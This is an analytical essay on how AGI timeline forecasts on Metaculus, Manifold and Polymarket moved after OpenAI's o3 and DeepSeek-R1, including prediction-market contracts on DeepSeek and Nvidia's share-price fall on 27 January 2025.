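o3's strengths in December 2024 were mathematics, programming and science questions. On the easier question, that helps with SAT mathematics, which was hardly the obstacle. In the comments on a Manifold market about the same milestone, *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, one trader claimed that AI had already met everything except the Turing test and the unity requirement. Another replied that no system had solved Montezuma's Revenge to the required degree. A third noticed a snag in the SAT rule: language models have probably seen many SAT questions in training, and no developer will remove them just to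 satisfy Metaculus. Longer chains of thought about equations don't remove any of these obstacles.

o3 had more to offer on the harder question, at least for programming. *Forecasting AGI*, a survey of the available markets that the blog Forecasting AI Futures published on 4 February 2025, gives GPT-4o 88.7% on MMLU and the older GPT-4 only 22% on APPS. From o3's result on SWE-bench Verified, its author guessed that o3 would get more than 50% on APPS, and expected robotics to hold up the question longest. Nothing in the o3 demonstration involved a robot.

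Metaculus has also loosened the harder question slightly. The rules quoted in *Forecasting AGI* required at least 75% in every MMLU subject as well as a 90% average. The February 2026 copy in Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus Question* keeps only the 90% average. An easier question should have an earlier date, so this change can't explain why the median was later in 2026.

### The weakly general AI question, copy by copy

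The table lists the surviving readings of the Metaculus question *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020). The last column gives the number of days from each reading to its median date.

| Forecasters | Date of reading | Median date | Middle half of the forecast | Days away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,516 | unknown | 12 Nov 2027 | Dec 2025 – June 2032 | |
| 1,523 | unknown | 21 Oct 2027 | Dec 2025 – Mar 2032 | |
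| 1,554 | stored 21 Dec 2024 | 11 Dec 2026 | | 720 |
| 1,581 | 30 Dec 2024 | 14 Oct 2026 | Sept 2025 – May 2029 | 653 |
| 1,663 | July 2025 | 2 May 2027 | Dec 2025 – May 2030 | 653 |
| 1,674 | Aug 2025 | 19 Apr 2027 | Jan 2026 – June 2030 | 596 |
| | Oct 2025 | 17 Oct 2027 | | 717 |
| about 1,700 | 20 Mar 2026 | 11 Apr 2028 | | 753 |
| about 1,800 | 26 July 2026 | 23 Aug 2028 | | 759 |
| about 1,800 | 26 Oct 2026 | 3 Sept 2027 | Sept 2026 – Nov 2029 | 312 |

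The order of the first rows is inferred from the number of forecasters, because the archive dates for the two oldest Metaculus copies, with 1,516 and 1,523 forecasters, are later than the forecasts they contain. The date of the reading with 1,581 forecasters is also uncertain. It is dated 30 December 2024 in a search engine's index, but the stored copy is marked 2 March 2025. If March is right, the median was 591 days away, not 653.

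No copy can be dated with confidence to early December 2024 or the weeks around o1, but the rate at which forecasters joined allows a rough estimate. Between the end of December and mid-July, 82 new forecasters joined, about two every five days. At that rate, the copy with 1,523 forecasters would date from early October 2024, a few weeks after o1-preview, when the median was still in late 2027. But if many people joined on the day o3 was announced, the copy could be from as late as mid-December.

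The size of o3's effect is therefore uncertain. The median fell by 372 days between the copy with 1,523 forecasters and the one with 1,581, and 314 days of that fall already appear in the copy stored on 21 December, one day after the demonstration. If that copy holds data from before the announcement, most of the fall happened during the autumn and o3 added about two months. If it includes the first day's reaction, o3 may account for nearly all of the fall. The median could move ten months in a day because the newest 50 or so forecasts carry about half the weight on a question of this size.

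The question attracted 27 new forecasters from 21 to 30 December, just after o3 was announced. That was about three a day, roughly seven times the later rate. Because newer forecasts get more weight, theirs would together hold almost 30% of the total, and all post-o3 forecasts would hold more if longtime users also returned to update.

### How a date can slip without anyone changing their mind

The median forecast date moved from October 2027 to October 2026, but the shift reversed within a year. By the end of October 2025, the median was back at 17 October 2027. In July 2026, the median date was ten months later than that.

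But a forecaster who has learned nothing new should also move the date. Suppose AGI has the same chance of arriving on each day until it does, at the constant rate λ used for time decay. The median wait is then ln 2/λ, however long people have already waited, so each day without AGI makes the median date one day later. A median 653 days away means a 32% chance of AGI within a year, and one 759 days away means a 28% chance.

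Measured by the time remaining until the median date, forecasts changed little in 2025. The median was 653 days away at the end of December 2024 and again in July 2025, 596 days away in August and 717 in October. By July 2026 it was 759 days away. Forecasters had become somewhat less optimistic, but most of the shift to a later date was elapsed time. If the copy with 1,523 forecasters dates from early October 2024, its median was about 1,115 days away, and the wait had shortened by about 462 days by New Year. By July 2026 it had lengthened again by about 106 days, less than a quarter of that reduction.

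This reasoning doesn't apply to every forecaster. Someone who expects AGI to come from one particular training run in 2027 has no reason to change the date while the run is on schedule. How the date should move also depends on the shape of the forecast, which the median alone doesn't show. The quartiles allow a check that doesn't assume a constant rate.

In the copy with 1,581 forecasters, 25% of the probability lay before 1 September 2025. When that day came without AGI, a forecaster who had learned nothing else would delete that quarter and scale up the rest. The new median is the date by which

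0.25 + 0.75/2 = 62.5%

of the original probability had accumulated. That date lies between the old median, October 2026, and the old upper quartile, May 2029. A lognormal curve, which has a long late tail like this forecast, puts it at about September 2027. The actual median at the end of August 2025 was 19 April 2027, five months earlier. The same calculation gives December 2027 for the end of October 2025, when the actual median was 17 October 2027, and January 2029 for late July 2026, when it was 23 August 2028. At each of these points the community's date was earlier than waiting alone would have made it. On this measure the shift of late 2024 hadn't reversed at all.

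A different curve would move these dates by some months. The direction is fairly safe, because each day that passes without AGI pushes the date in any long-tailed forecast back by more than a day. *Forecasting AGI* makes the same point about Manifold's prices from February 2025, where the chance of AGI rises quickly at first and more slowly after 2029. If AGI hasn't arrived by then, it has probably turned out to be harder than people thought, and governments have had more time to regulate or even pause development.

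Then the median dropped by almost a year in three months. On 26 October 2026 it stood at 3 September 2027, 312 days away, which implies a 56% chance of AGI within a year if the chance of arrival per day is constant. But the lower quartile was 23 September 2026, so at least a quarter of the probability was on dates that had already passed. Some forecasters may have meant this, since the judges could decide later that an existing system qualifies. The rest of that probability probably comes from people who forecast long ago and haven't updated, since forecasts on this question lapse only after 18 years. If all the probability on past dates is outdated, the median of what remains is well after September 2027.

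### The harder question did move back

The median on Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) behaved differently.

| Reading | Median date | Years away |
|---|---|---|
| undated, 1,421 forecasters | 29 Nov 2031 | |
| undated, probably autumn 2024 | 31 July 2032 | about 8 |
| start of 2025, as Wiblin gives it | July 2031 | 6.5 |
| 4 Feb 2025 | mid-2030 | 5.4 |
| stored 22 Feb 2025, 1,499 forecasters | 4 Apr 2030 | 5.1 |
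| late Jan 2026, as Wiblin gives it | Nov 2033 | 7.8 |
| 26 Feb 2026 | Apr 2033 | 7.1 |
| 15 Mar 2026 | Sept 2032 | 6.5 |
| 20 Mar 2026 | Aug 2032 | 6.4 |
| 26 July 2026 | Oct 2032 | 6.2 |
| 26 Oct 2026 | 8 Nov 2030 | 4.0 |

In the older copy from Metaculus, with 1,421 forecasters, the interquartile range runs from June 2027 to April 2042. Two of the 2026 readings come from pages that Longterm Wiki and its *Metaculus AGI Question* stored in March.

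The most widely circulated figures come from Wiblin (2026), *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?*, an episode of the careers charity 80,000 Hours' podcast. Rob Wiblin, its host, said in late January 2026 that the median had moved from July 2031 at the start of 2025 to November 2033, which he called a two-and-a-half-year extension. July 2031 is plausible for the first days of January 2025, since it falls between the July 2032 median of the previous autumn and the mid-2030 median of early February. But it is a poor baseline because the median was still falling. Measured from the February low, the extension is more than three and a half years.

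At a constant arrival rate, the median would have moved from 4 April 2030 to about March 2031 by the time Wiblin recorded his episode. The actual median was two years and eight months later. Before o3, the forecast time remaining was about eight years. It fell to five years in February 2025 and then rose to nearly eight, which for a while reversed the whole shift.

By the following autumn they had more than restored it. In October 2026 the median date was four years away, closer than at any earlier reading. On this question too, conclusions about the period depend heavily on which month is examined.

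It is odd that the general AI forecast moved in response to o3, because that question has a robotics requirement. If the undated copies are from early October 2024, the expected wait for weakly general AI shrank by about 40% by New Year, and the wait for general AI shrank by about 35% by late February. The similar proportions suggest that forecasters shortened their whole timeline instead of working through the two lists of requirements one by one, and that the general AI date partly reflects their mood about AI. Shortening both waits can be reasonable, because faster AI research would speed up robotics too, though o3 gave little direct evidence of that.

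The median on the harder question fell by about a year between New Year and 4 February, as much as it had around o3's announcement. DeepSeek released R1 in those weeks, and AI companies made several confident statements. The effects of the two can't be separated using the copies.

Manifold has a copy of the harder question under the same title, *When will the first general AI system be devised*. An undated version shows an expected date early in 2036, years later than any Metaculus median above. Only 23 people had traded, and the market displays an average, which is later than the median when a few people expect AGI near the end of the century.

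### Bets on AGI in 2025

Questions about 2025 alone had definite answers within a year. Manifold's market on weak AGI by the end of that year was at 29% in March and 6% in October. By October, only about a fifth of the time between March and the deadline was left, which would have lowered the probability to 7% even without any news. Traders therefore seem to have learned almost nothing over the summer that changed their view.

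When the market opened, its creator noted that Metaculus's median date for weakly general AI was 18 October 2025. That was earlier than any median after o3. Before the autumn of 2024, the date had already slipped by two years. Readers who first saw the October 2026 median that Christmas may have thought it was the earliest yet.

The market had different rules from Metaculus. It would resolve Yes only if its creator judged the system to be weak AGI and most industry experts agreed. He wrote that he basically expected such a system to exist, but was betting on No because he doubted the experts would recognise it. His traders' 29% is nonetheless close to the Metaculus forecast, which was about a one-in-three chance by the end of 2025 in the copy with 1,581 forecasters.

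The two sites' forecasts then diverged. At the end of August 2025, the lower quartile on Metaculus was 9 January 2026, so forecasters still gave weakly general AI nearly a 25% chance of arriving within about four months. The lower quartile had been 28 December 2025 in July, so it had moved only 12 days in six weeks. Manifold's March price, adjusted for the time that had passed, would have been about 13%. The most likely causes are Metaculus forecasts that nobody had updated and the rule that lets judges recognise a system after the fact.

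*Forecasting AGI* reported that on 4 February 2025 traders put the chance of OpenAI announcing AGI that year at 27% on Polymarket and 24% on Kalshi. Manifold's market on AGI actually arriving in 2025 was at 14%. It said the higher prices made some sense, because OpenAI might announce AGI as a marketing strategy. OpenAI also had a reason to wait, because Microsoft was due to lose access to its technology once it achieved AGI, which the two companies had reportedly defined as a system able to earn $100 billion in profits.

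On the day OpenAI presented o3, Metaculus opened a question about AGI claims, *Will a major AI lab claim in 2025 that they have developed* (2024). An undated copy of the page shows a community forecast of 5% from 355 forecasters, with the middle half of forecasts between 2% and 10%. Its layout matches copies from the summer of 2025. The question covered any major laboratory, so its probability should have been at least as high as Polymarket's for OpenAI alone. By the start of July, time decay would have brought Polymarket's 27% down to about 16%, still three times the Metaculus figure. Even allowing for differences in the rules, the Metaculus forecasters, who had no money at stake, look more accurate here. Polymarket's Yes shares ended at a tenth of a cent after $358,000 of trading, according to *OpenAI announces it has achieved AGI in 2025*, a page on Struct. A separate Metaculus question,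 on whether OpenAI would call GPT-5 AGI within 30 days of its release, also resolved No.

A trader who bought No at 73 cents in February earned 37% by the end of the year, far more than a Treasury bill paid. Polymarket later opened *OpenAI announces it has achieved AGI before 2027?* (2025), which was at 14% in May 2026, with only $68,600 of trading by then. The old contract would have decayed from 27% to about 20% by the same point in 2025.

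The comments on Manifold's *Will OpenAI hint at [read description] or claim to have AGI* best show how o3 affected such bets. The market had 1,800 traders and was at 22% in February 2025. Its description defined "hint" as OpenAI taking a step it had reserved for AGI, such as excluding a system from Microsoft's licence. Around the o3 launch, traders bought Ṁ6,000 of Yes, and one argued that presenting o3's ARC-AGI score was itself a hint. Another called o3 incredibly impressive but human-level in too few areas, and offered to buy Ṁ5,000 of No if the price reached 50%.

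Around New Year, trades went through at 21–23%. Then Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on his blog that the company was "now confident we know how to build AGI". A few comments later, a trader bought No at 32%. Another No order filled at 25%, and the buyer explained that Stargate, the data-centre project OpenAI had just announced, implied a fairly slow timeline. One user instead expected AGI around May because competition from DeepSeek would push OpenAI harder. The comments include no price from just before o3, so its effect is unknown, but Altman's statement alone seems to have raised the price by several points.

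Another archived copy of *Will OpenAI hint at [read description] or claim to have AGI*, stored in July, shows the market at 19%. That price is probably also from late winter, because the newest comment is the same as in the February copy. If it were from July, it would be well above the roughly 12% that time decay predicts.

### Why people say they changed their minds

Nobody has asked the roughly 1,600 people behind the Metaculus medians why they changed their forecasts. The only explanations come from a few people who follow AI closely and wrote down their reasons.

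Some people reported no change in their forecasts. Soon after o3, one commenter wrote online that he had taken it all into account in November 2023, when rumours spread of an OpenAI project called Q*. He had been fairly sure that adding some form of search to a language model would work, and uncertain only about when. Another commenter objected that a rumour is not a demonstration, and that if you hear secondhand that a coin favours heads 80 to 20, you should still learn something when it comes up heads. The reply was that you learn very little if the odds are 95 to 5.

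The arithmetic supports him if he really held the 95% forecast, because seeing something you had given a 95% chance can multiply the probability of any theory by at most 1/0.95, or about 1.05. But he admitted that he had no public forecast, only a private message from December 2023 without probabilities. His case shows why o3 could shock the general public when some specialists already expected it. It would also fit a Metaculus median that fell mostly before the announcement.

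Wiblin, who shared the early-2025 optimism, attributes it to a hope that the new models' reasoning would generalise. Developers had trained them on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and code. Earlier training to follow instructions had carried over remarkably well to almost everything users asked for, so people expected reasoning to carry over too. During 2025 it became clear that it mostly didn't. The models were much better at mathematics and programming, but couldn't reliably book a flight. A senior employee of an AI company told Wiblin that this had made him expect general AI later, because it ruled out one route to very rapid progress.

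His other technical reason is that there isn't enough computing power to keep extending the time models spend thinking. Wiblin attributed more than two-thirds of the gains to longer thinking. There were enough chips to go from no thinking time to a minute, but there aren't enough in the world to go from one minute to a hundred. He also cites the philosopher Toby Ord, who estimated that reinforcement learning of this kind might gain one-millionth as much from each unit of computation as the older training on text. The model has to produce hundreds of pages of attempts and learns only whether the final answer was right.

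Wiblin said he wasn't confident in this explanation. Companies have run into diminishing returns on one method before and then found another to scale up.

Greenblatt, who opened the Manifold market on public ARC-AGI puzzles, gave a reason similar to time decay. In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), he wrote that he had considered unusually fast progress in 2025 quite plausible. When it didn't happen, he lowered his probability that AI would fully automate AI research before 2028. He thought most of the remaining scenarios in which that happens required a breakthrough that broke the trend. He also saw a reasonable case that the steady progress of 2025 should raise the chance of full automation by 2033, but judged it the weaker consideration.

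*AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which AI takes over AI research in 2027, originally relied on a forecasting model that left out the fact that improvements get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Including it pushed the forecast dates back by one to two years, according to Wiblin. This correction was unrelated to the performance of any new AI model.

Metaculus users can also list and vote on factors that would shift the date on the harder question. In March 2026, a war between China and Taiwan had 84 votes, strong American regulation had 52, and reliable AI agents that can carry out more than 50 steps had 10. Most of these events haven't happened, so the votes show what forecasters worry about but do little to explain why forecasters changed their dates in 2025.

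In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, published in July, Wiblin (2026) called his earlier episode explaining the pessimism possibly the worst-timed thing he had ever published, because the pessimism ended almost immediately afterwards. Tens of thousands of programmers who used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 over December had concluded that they could leave an AI agent alone with a substantial project. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had called agents "slop" in October and described them as powerful alien tools two months later. As far as Wiblin could tell, nobody had solved any of the problems that supposedly stood in the way, and developers had just trained their models with more data and computation until the models made fewer mistakes per step.

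He also listed new evidence that longer thinking had contributed less to the gains than people had believed, which weakens one of his own reasons for the 2025 pessimism. He pointed to Epoch AI's index of 40 benchmarks, on which progress has been two to three times faster since reasoning models appeared in September 2024, with no slowdown in the months when forecasters were growing more pessimistic. He added that other analyses of the data show a smaller acceleration, but none shows a slump in late 2025.

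Metaculus users were slower than the programmers to change their views. The median date for general AI was still November 2033 in late January 2026, a month after the excitement over Claude Opus 4.5, but had moved more than a year earlier by mid-March. The median for weakly general AI was about 750 days away in July, no closer than in March, and moved earlier only between July and October.

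## DeepSeek-R1: markets on DeepSeek, on China's position and on Nvidia

Metaculus forecasts of when general AI would arrive moved earlier in the weeks around R1's release, but too much else happened then to say how much R1 contributed. R1's effect is easier to see where people bet on DeepSeek itself or on the companies it threatened. Polymarket users traded about $3 million across thirteen contracts on DeepSeek and its Chinese rivals. In the stock market, Nvidia, the American company whose chips most AI developers use, lost $593 billion in market value in one day, a week after DeepSeek released R1.

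### The week between the release and the sell-off

DeepSeek released R1 on Monday 20 January 2025, and its weights, prices and benchmark scores were public that day. Some of the facts that later alarmed investors had been public since December, when DeepSeek published V3, the model it built R1 on, and claimed that training V3 had cost about $5.6 million. The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz covered V3 on 31 December, and in *On DeepSeek's r1* he thought his earlier post had held up reasonably well.

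The wider press caught up over several days, as Sherwood News' *A quick and dirty timeline of the market’s DeepSeekFreak* (2025) shows. On 22 January Dow Jones mentioned R1 in a story about ByteDance's chatbot. On 23 January *Nature* reported that scientists were thrilled, partly because American export controls limit Chinese firms' access to the best AI chips. It quoted François Chollet, creator of the ARC puzzles, who thought R1 showed that efficiency matters more than computing scale alone. On Saturday 25 January the *Wall Street Journal* compared DeepSeek's $5.6 million with the $100 million to $1 billion that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said it cost to build a model. The comparison favoured DeepSeek, because its figure covered only the final training run and not the earlier experiments.

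That Friday afternoon Jeffrey Emanuel, a writer in Brooklyn, began a blog post arguing that Nvidia's shares would fall, with DeepSeek as one reason among several. By early Saturday the post was nearly 12,000 words long, and he shared it with an investors' forum and on Reddit and X, according to a MarketWatch article reposted in SemiWiki's *I was wondering how the big Nvidia short happened*.

The app-store ranking came last. Jiang reports in *Chinese AI disrupter DeepSeek claims top spot in US App Store* that DeepSeek's app had been in the American store since 10 January and offered R1 free and without limits, while OpenAI charged at least $20 a month for limited access to o1. On the morning of Monday 27 January, DeepSeek's app passed ChatGPT to become the most downloaded free app. The ranking was weak evidence of R1's quality, but anyone could check and understand it without knowing what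 a benchmark is.

By then the selling had started. At 1:20 a.m. New York time, hours before the American exchanges opened, *DeepSeek shakes up stocks as traders fear for U.S. tech leadership* (Vishnoi and Hsu, 2025) reported on nervous traders.

Slow news explains part of the delay, but there was also good news for Nvidia that week. OpenAI and its partners announced the Stargate data-centre project, and *Some Deep-ish Thoughts About DeepSeek* (Sosnick, 2025) reports that this lifted the shares of companies that supply AI. Nvidia overtook Apple as the world's most valuable company less than five days before the crash, according to the cryptocurrency site CryptoRank. An investor who grasped R1's importance and bet against Nvidia on 21 January would probably have been losing money by Friday. Over the weekend, people learned largely that other investors were worried too, which matters as much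 as the model does to someone deciding whether to sell.

Polymarket was quicker. Its contract on a US ban of DeepSeek counted events from 22 January and its contracts on first place counted from 23 January, so they probably opened around those dates, before most newspapers had covered R1.

### Third place on Chatbot Arena

By 23 January, R1 ranked third on Chatbot Arena, behind two of Google's Gemini models and ahead of OpenAI's o1 models, Jiang reports. Arena voters compare anonymous answers, so neither the excitement about DeepSeek nor R1's price is likely to have raised its ranking.

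AI Code to Success, in *How DeepSeek‑R1 Is Challenging OpenAI’s o1 and Shaping the AI Landscape*, gives R1's score as 1357 and o1's as 1352. The site gets the year wrong, so its figures need some caution. A five-point lead means voters would prefer R1 in about 51 of 100 comparisons. With style control on, the two models shared first place.

However, R1 was probably not ahead of every OpenAI model. The November 2024 update of GPT-4o had scored 1366 in early December, and if its score was about the same in January, it was about nine points above R1. R1 could still rank third because models with close scores can share a rank on the Arena. The difference mattered to anyone betting on DeepSeek, because Polymarket's contracts were decided by score. The contracts on first place also specified that style control be off, which was the less favourable setting for R1.

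### What Polymarket users bet on

Polyguana's *Will DeepSeek have the top AI model on February 28?* and Accrue's *Will DeepSeek have a #1 AI model this year?* record some prices for two of the contracts. For the others, Struct lists the amount traded, the number of traders and the last few trades.

| Contract | Traded | Traders | Outcome | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek first on 28 February 2025 | $703,000 | | No | Polyguana |
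| DeepSeek first at any time before April | $88,000 | 523 | No | Struct |
| DeepSeek first at any time before July | $90,000 | 451 | No | Struct |
| DeepSeek first on 30 June | $312,000 | 2,240 | No | Struct |
| DeepSeek first at any time in 2025 | $293,000 | | No | Accrue |
| DeepSeek above every OpenAI model before March | $60,000 | 650 | No | Struct |
| DeepSeek above every OpenAI model before June | $76,000 | 589 | No | Struct |
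| OpenAI's o3-mini above every DeepSeek model before March | $50,000 | 274 | No | Struct |
| American ban on DeepSeek before April | $547,000 | 918 | No | Struct |
| DeepSeek still the top free iPhone app on 31 January | $240,000 | 807 | Yes | Struct |

The contract for 28 February has the best price record. Its price was 5 cents on 30 January, 0.2 cents a day before the deadline and 0.05 cents in the last hour. The record starts three days after the stock-market panic, so the contract may have opened at a different price or peaked higher.

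On 3 January, before R1's release and 28 days before the January contract ended, DeepSeek had no option of its own and was included in "Other", which stood at 2%. Mousterou, who posted those odds, complained that traders were biased towards the established American companies and named DeepSeek among the probable future leaders. On 30 January, with 29 days left in the February contract, DeepSeek alone stood at 5%. That is more than double the earlier probability, a rise of at least 0.95 in log-odds, though a few small trades can have a large effect at such low prices.

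The later fall from 5 cents contains no sign that traders changed their minds. Time decay alone would have brought 5% with 29 days left down to

1 − 0.95^(1/29) ≈ 0.0018

with one day left, or about 0.2%, and that was the price.

Opening and peak prices do not survive for the contracts on first place before April or before July, but the February price gives an idea of what they should have been. If DeepSeek had a 5% chance of taking first place in any 29-day period, its chance was about 10% by the end of March, 23% by the end of June and 45% by the end of the year. A trader who paid much more than 10 cents on 30 January for first place before April was therefore more optimistic than traders in the busier February contract.

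The Yes price on the longer contract, for DeepSeek taking first place at any time in 2025, did rise at some point. It must have reached about 35 cents or higher, because one of the leading accounts bought No shares at an average of 65 cents. Others bought No at averages between 74 and 80 cents. Accrue gives no dates, so the price may have peaked in late January or in a later month when traders expected a new DeepSeek model.

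The 35% price was below the 45% implied by the February price of 5%, so the two contracts were at least consistent. Whether 5% a month was too high is a matter of judgement. To win, DeepSeek needed a new model within four weeks that beat Google's best and everyone else's. This was unlikely but imaginable, since it had just released V3 and R1 within a month of each other. A No outcome is almost as likely if the true chance was 5% as if it was 2%, so it is very weak evidence about which was right. Traders who thought the price was too high also had a reason to correct it, because buying No at 95 cents returned 5% in a month, far more than they could earn on the last few cents of a year-long contract.

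An outsider, xAI, took first place that February with Grok 3. In early January, traders had given it a 1% chance of leading at the end of that month. They were right to raise the odds of companies other than Google and OpenAI, but DeepSeek turned out to be the wrong one. Their weaker assumption was that DeepSeek would keep improving as fast as it had that winter. Epoch AI's *DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025)* lists a score of 139 for R1 and 141 for its May 2025 update on the Epoch AI benchmark index. The updated model ranked seventh when it came out. So 35% for the year was probably too high, though by less than the outcome suggests.

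The contracts on overtaking OpenAI were harder to call. R1 needed only a momentary lead before the deadline, which meant gaining about nine points on the GPT-4o update. In a June 2025 copy of the leaderboard in Cherry AI, a model with 7,300 votes has a margin of error of six or seven points, and a newly listed model has fewer votes and a wider margin. Chance alone might have carried R1 past OpenAI for a day. But OpenAI could also raise its score with another update, as it had done in November. Even a fairly high opening price would have been reasonable. The March version had 650 traders, more than either of the contracts on first place before April or July, and they presumably saw that it was close.

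OpenAI's o3-mini did not overtake R1 on the Arena either, although it scored higher on the consultancy Artificial Analysis's index of reasoning, knowledge, mathematics and coding. *AI race heats up* (Ngo, 2025) reports March 2025 scores of 66 for o3-mini, 62 for o1 and 60 for R1. The Arena ranks models by voters' preferences in chat, so anyone who bought shares in o3-mini because it was the better reasoner lost money, as holders of shares in OpenAI's reasoning models had before.

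Questions about politics and popularity drew more money than most of the questions about quality. Polymarket's contract on a TikTok ban had recently resolved Yes, which gave traders a precedent for banning a Chinese app. But the DeepSeek contract required a legally enforceable ban that kept most Americans from using DeepSeek's models, so a ban on government devices would not have been enough. The app's popularity was a safer bet, as DeepSeek was still first in the American app store on 31 January. Another Struct page shows $174,000 of trading on whether it would still be first a week later.

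### Forecasts of a Chinese lead

Few forecasters had expected a Chinese model to reach third place so soon. In October 2024 the RAND Forecasting Initiative, a public forecasting site attached to the American research organisation RAND, posted the question *In the next 12 months, will a Large Language Model built by* (2024). In response, 88 people estimated the chance that a Chinese organisation would have a model in the Arena's top three within a year. The question resolved Yes after three and a half months, when R1 was listed on 23 January.

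The crowd's forecast was about 27% at the end of October and 24% on 23 November, according to RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions*, and it ended at 30%. At a constant rate, 27% a year means a median wait of more than two years. The small crowd also reacted slowly to R1. By the final forecast, R1 had been public for three days, DeepSeek claimed that it matched o1, and the one remaining step was for the Arena to list it. Yet the forecast was only six points higher than in November. The 88 forecasters made 231 forecasts, an average of fewer than three each, so most of them had probably not looked at the question since the release.

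A 30% forecast that resolves Yes is not necessarily a bad one, but other evidence from before R1 also suggests that forecasters were not thinking about DeepSeek. Manifold's market on the best AI at the end of 2025 had 65 traders when it was archived on 17 January. The highest-priced Chinese companies were SenseTime at 2% and 01.AI at 1.1%, and DeepSeek does not appear among the options shown in the archived copy. In December, Good Judgment Open had opened a question on which organisation would be first the following November, with five American companies and "Another organization" as the options.

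(The same Manifold copy has OpenAI at 60%, against 39% in the version with 59 traders. It is the one surviving price that fits a rise in OpenAI's year-end odds after o3. But OpenAI stood at only 33% on Polymarket in the first week of January, so a few enthusiastic Manifold traders are the likelier cause.)

The *State of AI Report*, an annual review that publishes predictions and grades them a year later, predicted in 2024 that an open-source alternative would beat o1 on a range of reasoning benchmarks. Its *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) counts this as correct because of R1's results in mathematics and programming.

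After R1, traders moved from betting on the top three to betting on first place. Polymarket's contract on whether any Chinese model would reach first place on the Arena in 2025 drew $338,000 from 893 traders, according to Struct. A tie would have counted as Yes, but No shares ended at 99.9 cents. On Manifold, a market on whether China would have the best language model by the end of 2025 was at 17% in a copy of the page saved in August. By December, Alibaba was the only Chinese company left among the options shown in Manifold's main year-end market, at 1%.

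The strangest of these prices is from Manifold's *DeepSeek will have the best language model in the world*, a market on whether DeepSeek would be best "by a clear margin" on 1 February 2026. The price was 11% in April 2025. A lead of 90 points on the Arena, or about 63 votes in 100 against the runner-up, would have been enough for it to resolve Yes, but on the June leaderboard Google led the next developer, OpenAI, by only 53 points. Only ten people had traded, with Ṁ638 in total, and nobody had much to gain by correcting the price.

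Traders have since become much more sceptical. In May 2026 they gave a Chinese model a 2–3% chance of being in first place by the end of June, according to Polymarket's *Will a Chinese AI model become #1 by June 30?* (2025). A contract that runs to the end of 2026 traded on Struct at 6 to 8 cents in June, with a volume of only $25,000. That contract is harder to win than the 2025 one because a tie does not count.

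### How large the gap turned out to be

The American lead in Arena scores shrank and then grew again. The best American model was 103 points ahead of the best Chinese one in January 2024 and 23 points ahead in February 2025, according to Stanford University AI Index figures in Voronoi's *Comparing U.S. vs. Chinese AI Model Performance*. In a direct comparison, the share of voters who would choose the American model fell from about 64% to 53%.

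The AI Index ends a few weeks after R1's release, a moment that flatters China. On 12 June 2025 Google led the leaderboard with 1478 points, and the top six models all came from Google, OpenAI and xAI. The sixth had 1417, so the best Chinese model was probably at least 61 points behind Google's. With a 61-point lead, Google's model would win about 59 votes in 100. DeepSeek had updated R1 two weeks earlier, so the gap was not simply the result of comparing an old Chinese model with new American ones.

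Those few weeks may have misled forecasters in both directions. In the autumn of 2024, the RAND crowd looked back on a year of American dominance and underestimated how soon a Chinese model would reach the top three. Traders who bet after January 2025 on DeepSeek taking first place had seen the gap narrow by 80 points in a year, and if that trend had continued, China would have been ahead by the summer. But the gap between two countries' best models depends heavily on who released last. Between releases it can widen by dozens of points without any lasting change in what each country can build.

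The gap between third place and first was also larger than it looked. By autumn 2026 the *State of AI Report* had graded another of its predictions as correct, that a Chinese laboratory would overtake the American leaders on a major leaderboard. Its evidence was that Kimi K3, a Chinese model, reached first place on the Arena's web development board in July 2026. The report adds that Kimi K3 led on one kind of task, not overall, so the Polymarket contracts, which use the overall text ranking, would still not have paid out.

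### Nvidia's fall on 27 January

Nvidia's shares were down more than 13% by late morning on 27 January, according to OPB's *US stock markets tumble as investors worry about DeepSeek* (2025), and closed 17% lower. The $593 billion loss was the largest one-day loss by any company in the history of the American stock market, according to Fortune (2025). These figures imply a market value of about $3.5 trillion on Friday and $2.9 trillion on Monday evening. Nvidia had passed Apple only days before and was now far behind it, so a contract on Nvidia being the largest company at the end of January will have lost most of its value that morning.

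By Tuesday afternoon Nvidia's shares had risen more than 6% from Monday's close, recovering roughly $175 billion. This was three-tenths of the loss, because a share that has fallen 17% must rise about 20% to regain its earlier price.

These sums are not comparable with the volumes on Polymarket, because market value is the share price multiplied by all existing shares, most of which did not change hands that day. But each seller had real money at risk, and traders can earn far more by correcting a wrong price on Nvidia's shares than on a contract with $88,000 of trading.

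Economists usually measure such a shock with an event study, which subtracts from a share's return the return that the wider market would have led one to expect:

abnormal return = return on the share − β × return on the market,

where β is how strongly the share normally moves with the market. The Nasdaq index, which consists largely of technology companies, fell 3% on 27 January. With β = 1, Nvidia's abnormal return was −14%, and with β = 2 it was −11%. Either figure is enormous for a day. Both are somewhat too small, because Nvidia was itself one of the biggest drags on the index, so part of the shock is in the number being subtracted.

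Choosing the date is the harder problem. An event study normally starts when the news becomes public, which for R1 was 20 January. Nvidia became the most valuable company in the world in the following days, so a study with a three-day window from the release would probably have found that R1 was good for Nvidia. A study of 27 January finds a large loss, but trading that day was also influenced by Emanuel's post, the app-store ranking and investors' guesses about what other investors would do. The $593 billion loss therefore measures the panic over DeepSeek rather than the effect of R1 alone.

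### Why the shares fell

The simplest explanation is that cheaper AI needs fewer chips. The biggest technology companies had been telling investors to expect years of heavy spending, on the theory that more chips and more data produce much better models. If DeepSeek had matched them with a fraction of the hardware, as another Sherwood News article argued that day, much of that spending was a mistake. *Barron's* estimated that DeepSeek's service cost one twenty-seventh as much as OpenAI's.

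The pattern of losses fits this explanation well. The SOX index of chip companies fell more than 9%, its worst day since 2020, and Broadcom, a competitor of Nvidia, fell about 17%. Energy companies that expected to power new data centres, such as Vistra and Constellation, also fell sharply. The rest of the technology sector, which includes companies that benefit from buying cheap models, fell much less. One market specialist told *Fortune* that he had never seen a bigger discrepancy between chip companies and the rest of the sector. On Tuesday the Nasdaq regained nearly 2% while the SOX barely rose. If investors had mainly feared that American companies were losing their lead in AI, software companies that sell AI should have fallen further.

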